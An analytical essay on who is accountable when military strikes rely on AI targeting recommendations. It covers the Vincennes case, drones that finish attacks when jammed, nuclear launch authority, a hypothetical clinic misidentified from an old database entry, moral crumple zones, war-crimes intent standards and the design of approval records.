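Suppose waiting would let a real attacker kill 40 sailors. If the object might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard, firing causes fewer expected deaths whenever the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. If it might be an airliner carrying 290, the chance has to be above 88 percent. The crew has equally little time in both cases, so time pressure alone cannot settle whether to fire without a proper check. This calculation does not fully capture a captain's duties to the crew and under the law of war.

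The calculation also depends on whether the crew can still act after waiting. An F-14 carrying only unguided bombs would have had to come within about two miles of the Vincennes to attack. The ship fired when the aircraft was ten miles away, more than a minute's flight from that range. But the crew could not rule out missiles with a range of 13 miles, and each second of waiting left less time for a second shot if the first missed.

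### Drones that finish an attack without a link

Radio jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator in the last part of the flight. In one common design, the operator marks a vehicle on the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the picture disappears. Bode cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukraine's army used loitering munitions (drones that circle before diving on a target) that did not need human approval for the final attack. Those reports are good evidence that the practice had begun, but they don't reliably show how common it is in late 2026.

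"Without human approval" can describe two very different attacks. If the link to the drone fails after the operator has chosen a vehicle, the operator can no longer cancel the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a child could run up to the vehicle or the software could switch to the car beside it. A guided missile already carries similar risks, often for much longer. If the link fails five kilometres away, before the operator has chosen a target, the drone has three minutes of flight left and must either find a target itself or give up.

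When a drone abandons an attack, the force usually loses the drone and the opportunity, but it can often send another drone. A mistaken attack on a family's car cannot be undone. There is therefore a good case for letting a drone finish an attack on a vehicle its operator has chosen, and a much weaker one for letting it look for a new target when it is jammed. The exception is a target that is about to kill someone, such as a rocket launcher preparing to fire.

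Military competition creates pressure to fire without human approval. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Task & Purpose that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. The article gives no evidence for this beyond his statement. Even if he is right, such a weapon would press soldiers within its range to decide quickly, but it would not make it urgent to attack a parked lorry.

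### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president might have only minutes of that to decide on a response. Even so, President Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their position suggests that a short deadline is not enough to justify automation.

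This is because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and provoke a real attack in return, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Waiting can also be less dangerous than the deadline suggests, because submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate hours later. Planners would see waiting as more dangerous if they feared losing their land-based missiles or the leaders who would give the order to retaliate.

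False alarms strengthen the case for a human decision. Suppose a warning system wrongly reports a major attack once every ten years, while the chance of a real one is one in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one attack, so a machine that launched on every warning would be wrong about 99 percent of the time. *Machine Failing* recounts a false alarm in 1979, when data from a training tape entered US warning computers at the same time as a circuit failed at a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that did not exist. A person can compare such a warning with data from radars and satellites that do not depend on the same computer.

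The statement by Biden and Xi was a political commitment with no means of verification. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not specify what a leader must be able to check first. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. The human role in informing the decision matters because a president with a few minutes to decide would depend on other people's reports of what the sensors showed, as the captain of the Vincennes did.

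## Who answers for a strike approved on a machine's advice?

An officer who signs an approval may mean that they examined the evidence, that they found it convincing, or only that they had the authority to agree. The signature looks the same in each case. After a mistake, people tend to assume the officer examined the evidence, and blame them accordingly.

Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* warns that authorisation can become a "nominal input" that makes a strike look legitimate although nobody has judged whether it is lawful. Villar argues that this happens because targeting software gives operators a finished target profile without the circumstances they would need to interpret it. This explanation fits software that shows only a label and a score, but it fits less well when operators can open the images and reports behind the profile and have time to read them.

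In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Khyati Singh proposes three tests of a real approval. The operator should be able to explain why the software recommended the target, have enough time to assess the recommendation, and be free to reject it however high its confidence rating. An officer could pass all three and still approve a school as a barracks, because "the database lists it as a barracks" is a correct explanation of the recommendation. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army site, suggests that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence the force holds "independent of the AI", which would expose this problem.

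### A clinic listed as a workshop

Suppose a database lists a building as an armed group's radio workshop. The group left three years ago and a clinic moved in, but nobody updated the entry. Software copies the entry into a list of 300 targets and displays the date of the copy, last Tuesday, instead of the date when someone last looked at the building. An analyst confirms that the coordinates match the database, and a lawyer advises that the group's radio workshop would be a lawful target. A colonel has told one major to get through the list in five hours, which leaves a minute for each target. The major reads the summary and approves the strike after 50 seconds, and the missile kills 12 people.

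| Person | What they could honestly confirm | What they might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Database manager | The entry was right when someone made it | Leaving it unchecked for three years |
| Analyst | The coordinates match the entry | Comparing the entry with nothing else |
| Lawyer | A radio workshop would be a lawful target | Not asking when anyone last saw it |
| Major | The summary described a lawful target | Approving it without asking for more time or evidence |
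| Colonel | The list served the campaign's aims | Allowing one minute per target |
| Developer | The software copied the entry correctly | Displaying a misleading date |

The lawyer's advice depended on the analyst's work, the analyst relied on the database, and the major relied on everyone. Each could defend what they had confirmed, but no one had confirmed that the building was still a workshop.

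Where a headquarters puts the approval affects who gets the blame. If the major signs for each target, investigators will probably start with the major. If the colonel instead approves a general rule, such as "strike every workshop on the list", the colonel has to defend the rule. A headquarters could also make the database manager reconfirm each entry in writing before a campaign, which would put responsibility on the person best placed to find this error. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" to help people keep moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. In the clinic case, an advance authorisation would help only if it set conditions that the building failed, such as a sighting within the past month.

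### Is the commander responsible?

Military doctrine holds the commander responsible, which has the advantage that neither the colonel nor the major can avoid questions by blaming the software. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, notes that "just following orders" has not been a defence since at least the end of the Second World War, so in principle following an AI's instructions would not be one either.

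However, "responsible" can mean that someone must explain what happened, deserves blame or should be punished. The doctrine is convincing in the first sense, since the colonel ran the operation and should have to explain it. It does not establish that the major deserves punishment for missing something the screen concealed.

The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's software at 2.47 in the morning, with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have built up a picture of activity around the target over 16 hours. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, puts one question to the allied staff and authorises the strike. It goes as planned, but the commander thinks about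 it for the next six months because Australia has not published a standard for such a decision.

According to the article, commanders in this position must answer for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed" and cannot fully audit. In Defence Connect's *AI on the battlefield*, Benjamin Wood of Australian Army headquarters makes a similar point, that militaries want to understand and predict their weapons but people struggle to explain how machine-learning systems reach their results.

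Commanders have always relied on equipment they did not build. A pilot does not have to audit an altimeter, because engineers have tested it and established the conditions in which it works. Relying on targeting software could also be reasonable if someone had measured its error rate on similar targets and told the commander. A confidence score of 0.94 does not replace that measurement.

The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one aloud. The legal officer would then go through five questions. The 30 seconds available at 2.47 allow six seconds per question, so staff would need to prepare most of the answers before the recommendation arrived. The article also reminds commanders that they can say no.

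### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person with only limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, although here the person protects the technology.

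Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the pumps that were cooling it. News coverage blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and the control room's design had misled the operators.

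In 2018 a self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car, were off whenever that software was driving. Media coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber.

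The operators shut off the pumps and the driver looked away, and Elish does not deny that these were mistakes. She argues that the public and official investigators give too much weight to the last person's mistake and too little to the earlier decisions that made it likely. She is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she expects those perceptions to influence liability.

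The major in the clinic case fits this description well. The display hid the age of the data, and the colonel's order left no time to look for it. But operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its operators could not see, and the manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish points out that those accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. News of a bombed clinic would spread within hours, before anyone had looked at how the software displayed dates.

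Suppose instead that the screen had shown "last observed three years ago" and the major had approved the strike anyway. The deadline would still explain some of the failure, but the major would have had a reason to stop, so calling the major a crumple zone would excuse too much.

The school strike at Minab does not fit the idea neatly, because nobody has publicly blamed an individual operator. Officials have described a mistake without naming who made it. The internal inquiry reportedly described the strike as a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele criticises this description for overlooking the series of steps, some possibly involving AI, that led to the final decision.

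AI can shield people from blame as well as expose them to it. Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that automated target recognition helps exonerate those who pursue endless wars. In the clinic case, the colonel could blame the major's judgement or the developer's software, whichever was more convenient.

### Responsibility for the pace and the settings

Another position is that responsibility lies mainly with the institution, because it chose the software and set the pace. One test is to ask whose different decision would have saved the clinic. A more careful major with the same screen and minute to decide would probably have approved the strike too. If the colonel had allowed time for a recent image, or the developer had displayed the date of the last observation, someone would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

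This points to the colonel, the developer, and whoever accepted the software without testing how it handled old entries. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo emphasizes configuration. Bo writes that such platforms let planners choose which data to use and can flag old data, so failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. If the platform in the clinic case had an option to show the last observation and the headquarters left it off, most of the developer's share of the blame would shift to the headquarters.

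The developer may be hard to hold liable in any case. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) contrasts targeting software with self-driving cars, whose makers face regulators and courts. The US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Boyle v. United Technologies also gives military contractors some protection. People harmed by a design defect generally cannot sue the manufacturer if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. The developer of a misleading date field might therefore owe no damages if the Pentagon had approved it.

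The institutional position is vulnerable to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls "the problem of many hands". When dozens of people contribute to a failure, each can plausibly say that someone else's part mattered more. Blaming the system can then protect a colonel as effectively as blaming the operator. Investigators who blame the institution therefore need to name the people who set the deadline and accepted the display.

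### What a war crimes prosecutor has to prove

A person can deserve blame without being guilty of a war crime, because a prosecutor has to prove what the accused had in mind as well as what they did. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Someone who directs a missile at a clinic in the honest belief that it is a radio workshop does not intend to attack a clinic.

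Some courts have accepted that recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crimes conviction. *Recklessness, Intent and War Crimes* (2021) traces this position in targeting cases to the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal's judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough. Negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen, is generally not enough to convict someone who takes part in an attack.

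The major would probably be innocent under any of these standards, because the screen gave no sign of the risk. If it had shown the three-year-old date, a prosecutor could argue recklessness but would still have to prove that the major noticed the date and understood its importance. The Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarizes another article by Bo, which reaches a similar conclusion about people working with autonomous systems. Because the technology changes what people are aware of, it could often be impossible to prove even lower forms of intent, in which a person foresees a result and accepts it. Coco argues that courts must therefore consider automation bias and complacency when judging an operator's guilt.

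The colonel's case is harder. Suppose an audit had found that 2 percent of the database's entries were out of date. Any particular target would have a 2 percent chance of being wrong, but in a list of 300 the colonel should expect six wrong entries and could be 99.8 percent sure of at least one. It is unclear which figure a court should use. If near-certainty of some error were enough for guilt, a prosecutor could charge almost anyone who commanded a large bombing campaign. But rejecting that standard in every case would let a colonel ignore a known fault without legal risk as long as nobody identified the buildings it affected.

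The colonel's response to the audit is a better test. At 15 minutes each, comparing all 300 entries with recent images would take 75 hours, or one shift for about ten analysts. Refusing that check for fixed buildings, with no urgent reason, looks much more like recklessness than merely knowing that databases contain errors.

The legal argument over Minab depends on the distinction between intent and recklessness. US officials have said that the country would not "deliberately target" a school, according to Lawfare. That denies intent but does not answer an allegation of recklessness. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) reports that the mission found the strike to be an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. The paragraph quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026)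 likewise names the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, whereas EconoTimes reported a different crime, directing an attack at a civilian object.

The Opinio Juris commentary disputes the mission's reasoning, and Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The United States did not answer the mission's questions, and the mission had no full account of the internal investigation. The mission applied the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is much lower than the proof a criminal court requires. It also attributed the crime to "the United States", whereas a criminal court would have to establish what a particular person knew.

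Bo argued in March that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime but can be evidence of one. Bo thought the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. This seems too strong for the staff as a group, since someone who had read only the database entry may have had no doubts about the target. It is more persuasive for the senior commanders who, according to later reports, bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old.

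Military law can also punish lesser faults. An American officer who negligently fails to perform a duty can be charged with dereliction, even without proof that they meant to harm civilians. That charge would fit the colonel's conduct in the clinic case better than a war crimes charge, though victims may think it too minor for 12 deaths.

### What command responsibility adds

Officers who say that a commander is responsible for everything a unit does usually mean that the commander must answer for it professionally. In criminal law, command responsibility is narrower. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates if the commander knew, or should have known, about them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than intent.

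Command responsibility does not apply to the colonel in the clinic case. The colonel's subordinates made mistakes but committed no crime, so there was no crime that the colonel should have prevented.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose closing this gap by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have a duty to make sure engineers had tested it properly, to monitor it and to step in when it went wrong. Their duty to discipline subordinates would apply to the people behind the software. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the parts of the system they control. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault, and think judges can adapt existing law without new treaties.

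In the clinic case, this would let a prosecutor argue that the colonel should have known the software was passing on old entries. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one because it cannot intend anything. To convict the colonel, a court would in effect have to create an offence of negligent targeting. That offence may be justified, but it would be a bigger change than the comparison with subordinates implies, and legislators would be better placed than judges to set its limits. The comparison is weaker still for the developer, who had no power to stop the strike.

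Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. The colonel might be liable under this rule after reading the audit. But the rule would need a threshold, because any targeting method produces some errors, and a flawed system may still make fewer than the staff it replaced.

### What a state owes when nobody is guilty

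A country can break the law of war even if none of its soldiers has committed a crime. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a country is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Nobody has to prove what the major or the colonel was thinking, only that the country failed in one of its duties, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Planning a strike on a fixed building that nobody had looked at for three years would probably be such a failure.

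If the clinic had moved in an hour before the strike, and no one could have discovered this in time, the country would probably not have breached that duty, even though the same 12 people would have died. State responsibility therefore covers some, but not all, mistakes by people who are not guilty of any crime.

A country that breaches the law owes reparation to those it harmed, and it can provide it before anyone is convicted. Common Dreams reported that, after the Minab strike, Amnesty International called for the prosecution of suspects where there was enough evidence and for full reparation to victims and their families, including compensation and rehabilitation.

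Enforcement is weak because international courts can usually hear a claim against a country only with its consent. Governments often pay without accepting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability. It also paid China $28 million for bomb damage to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA dismissed one officer over the embassy bombing and reprimanded six others, but no court convicted anyone for either attack. Money can help families, but they don't learn from a payment without an admission who made the mistake or whether anyone has corrected it.

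### Would anyone answer if no human signed?

The clinic case shows that a signature does not guarantee a guilty person, although some defenders of human approval argue that nobody would be answerable without one. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a "responsibility gap" that can arise when a human relies on an algorithm, as well as when the algorithm acts alone. In either situation, there may be no person with the state of mind the crime requires.

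Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers' mistakes already leave the same gap, so autonomous weapons are a special concern only if they widen it. A response to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), rejects the idea that such gaps are inevitable. Heller is right that a pilot who honestly mistakes a clinic for a workshop is no more guilty than the major. But software can repeat one error across hundreds of targets, and an institution can test for that error beforehand, which it cannot do for a pilot's momentary lapse.

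If the colonel had removed the major and set the software to approve every entry on the list automatically, the colonel would still be answerable for switching it on. Responsibility might even be clearer, because the colonel could no longer point to the major's signature. If the major's approval was only a formality, removing it would barely reduce accountability and would show who made the important decision.

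Dropping the signature would also remove the only person who might have refused. Even with a minute per target, a major from that town might have recognised the clinic. The case for keeping the signature is therefore strongest when the signer can find something out and act on it. Keeping it only to have someone to blame would make the signer what Elish calls a "liability sponge".

### A record that can separate a check from a formality

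*The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability* points out that the law concerns the decision to attack, not its result. Photographs of a ruined clinic are a good reason to investigate, but they rarely prove what the person who approved the strike knew. Investigators need a record made at the time to establish that.

The table compares two possible records of the major's approval, one after a real check of a building that was still a workshop and one from the clinic case.

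| What to record | After a real check | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver opened | A drone image and two reports | The software's summary |
| Last observation of the building | Yesterday | Three years ago |
| Time spent | Seven minutes | 50 seconds |
| Dissent | An analyst doubted the building's use, so the approver requested a new image | None |
| Reason for approval | "Antennas on roof, armed guards at 21:40" | "Valid target" |

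Together, these entries would make it difficult to present a formality as a real check, but none is conclusive alone. A file can stay open for seven minutes while the officer answers the telephone. If no dissent is recorded, everyone may have agreed, people may have been afraid to object, or the software may have had nowhere to enter an objection.

The system should save the screen exactly as the approver saw it. If staff correct the database after the strike, an investigator who opens the entry a month later will see a clinic and may wonder how the major missed it. The saved screen would show last Tuesday's date. That would help clear the major and lead the investigator to ask who designed the display and who accepted it.

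A log that covered only the major's actions would make the crumple zone worse, by providing precise evidence against the person with the least control. It would show 300 approvals at about 50 seconds each, a pace that reflects the colonel's order more than the major's character. The log should therefore also include the order that set the five-hour deadline, the software's version and settings, any warnings that staff dismissed, and the name of whoever dismissed them.

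Bo mentions blockchain-based audit trails, which make it hard to alter an entry later without detection. But they would also preserve a date that was misleading when it was entered.

The Cove proposes an after-action record for strikes based on AI recommendations, listing the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Headquarters would review these records together. If units also keep them for successful strikes, reviewers can find cases where an officer approved a target without evidence and happened to be right. The 2.47 am strike would be worth studying too, because the article says its commander was lucky to have invented the right procedure.

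Officers may write more defensively if they expect a prosecutor to read their reasons, and analysts may hesitate to record a doubt that could embarrass a superior. A force could reduce the analysts' hesitation by letting them send a copy of any objection to an inspector outside their chain of command. The same inspector could automatically receive the full record after any strike reported to have killed civilians, so that the command under investigation could not withhold it.
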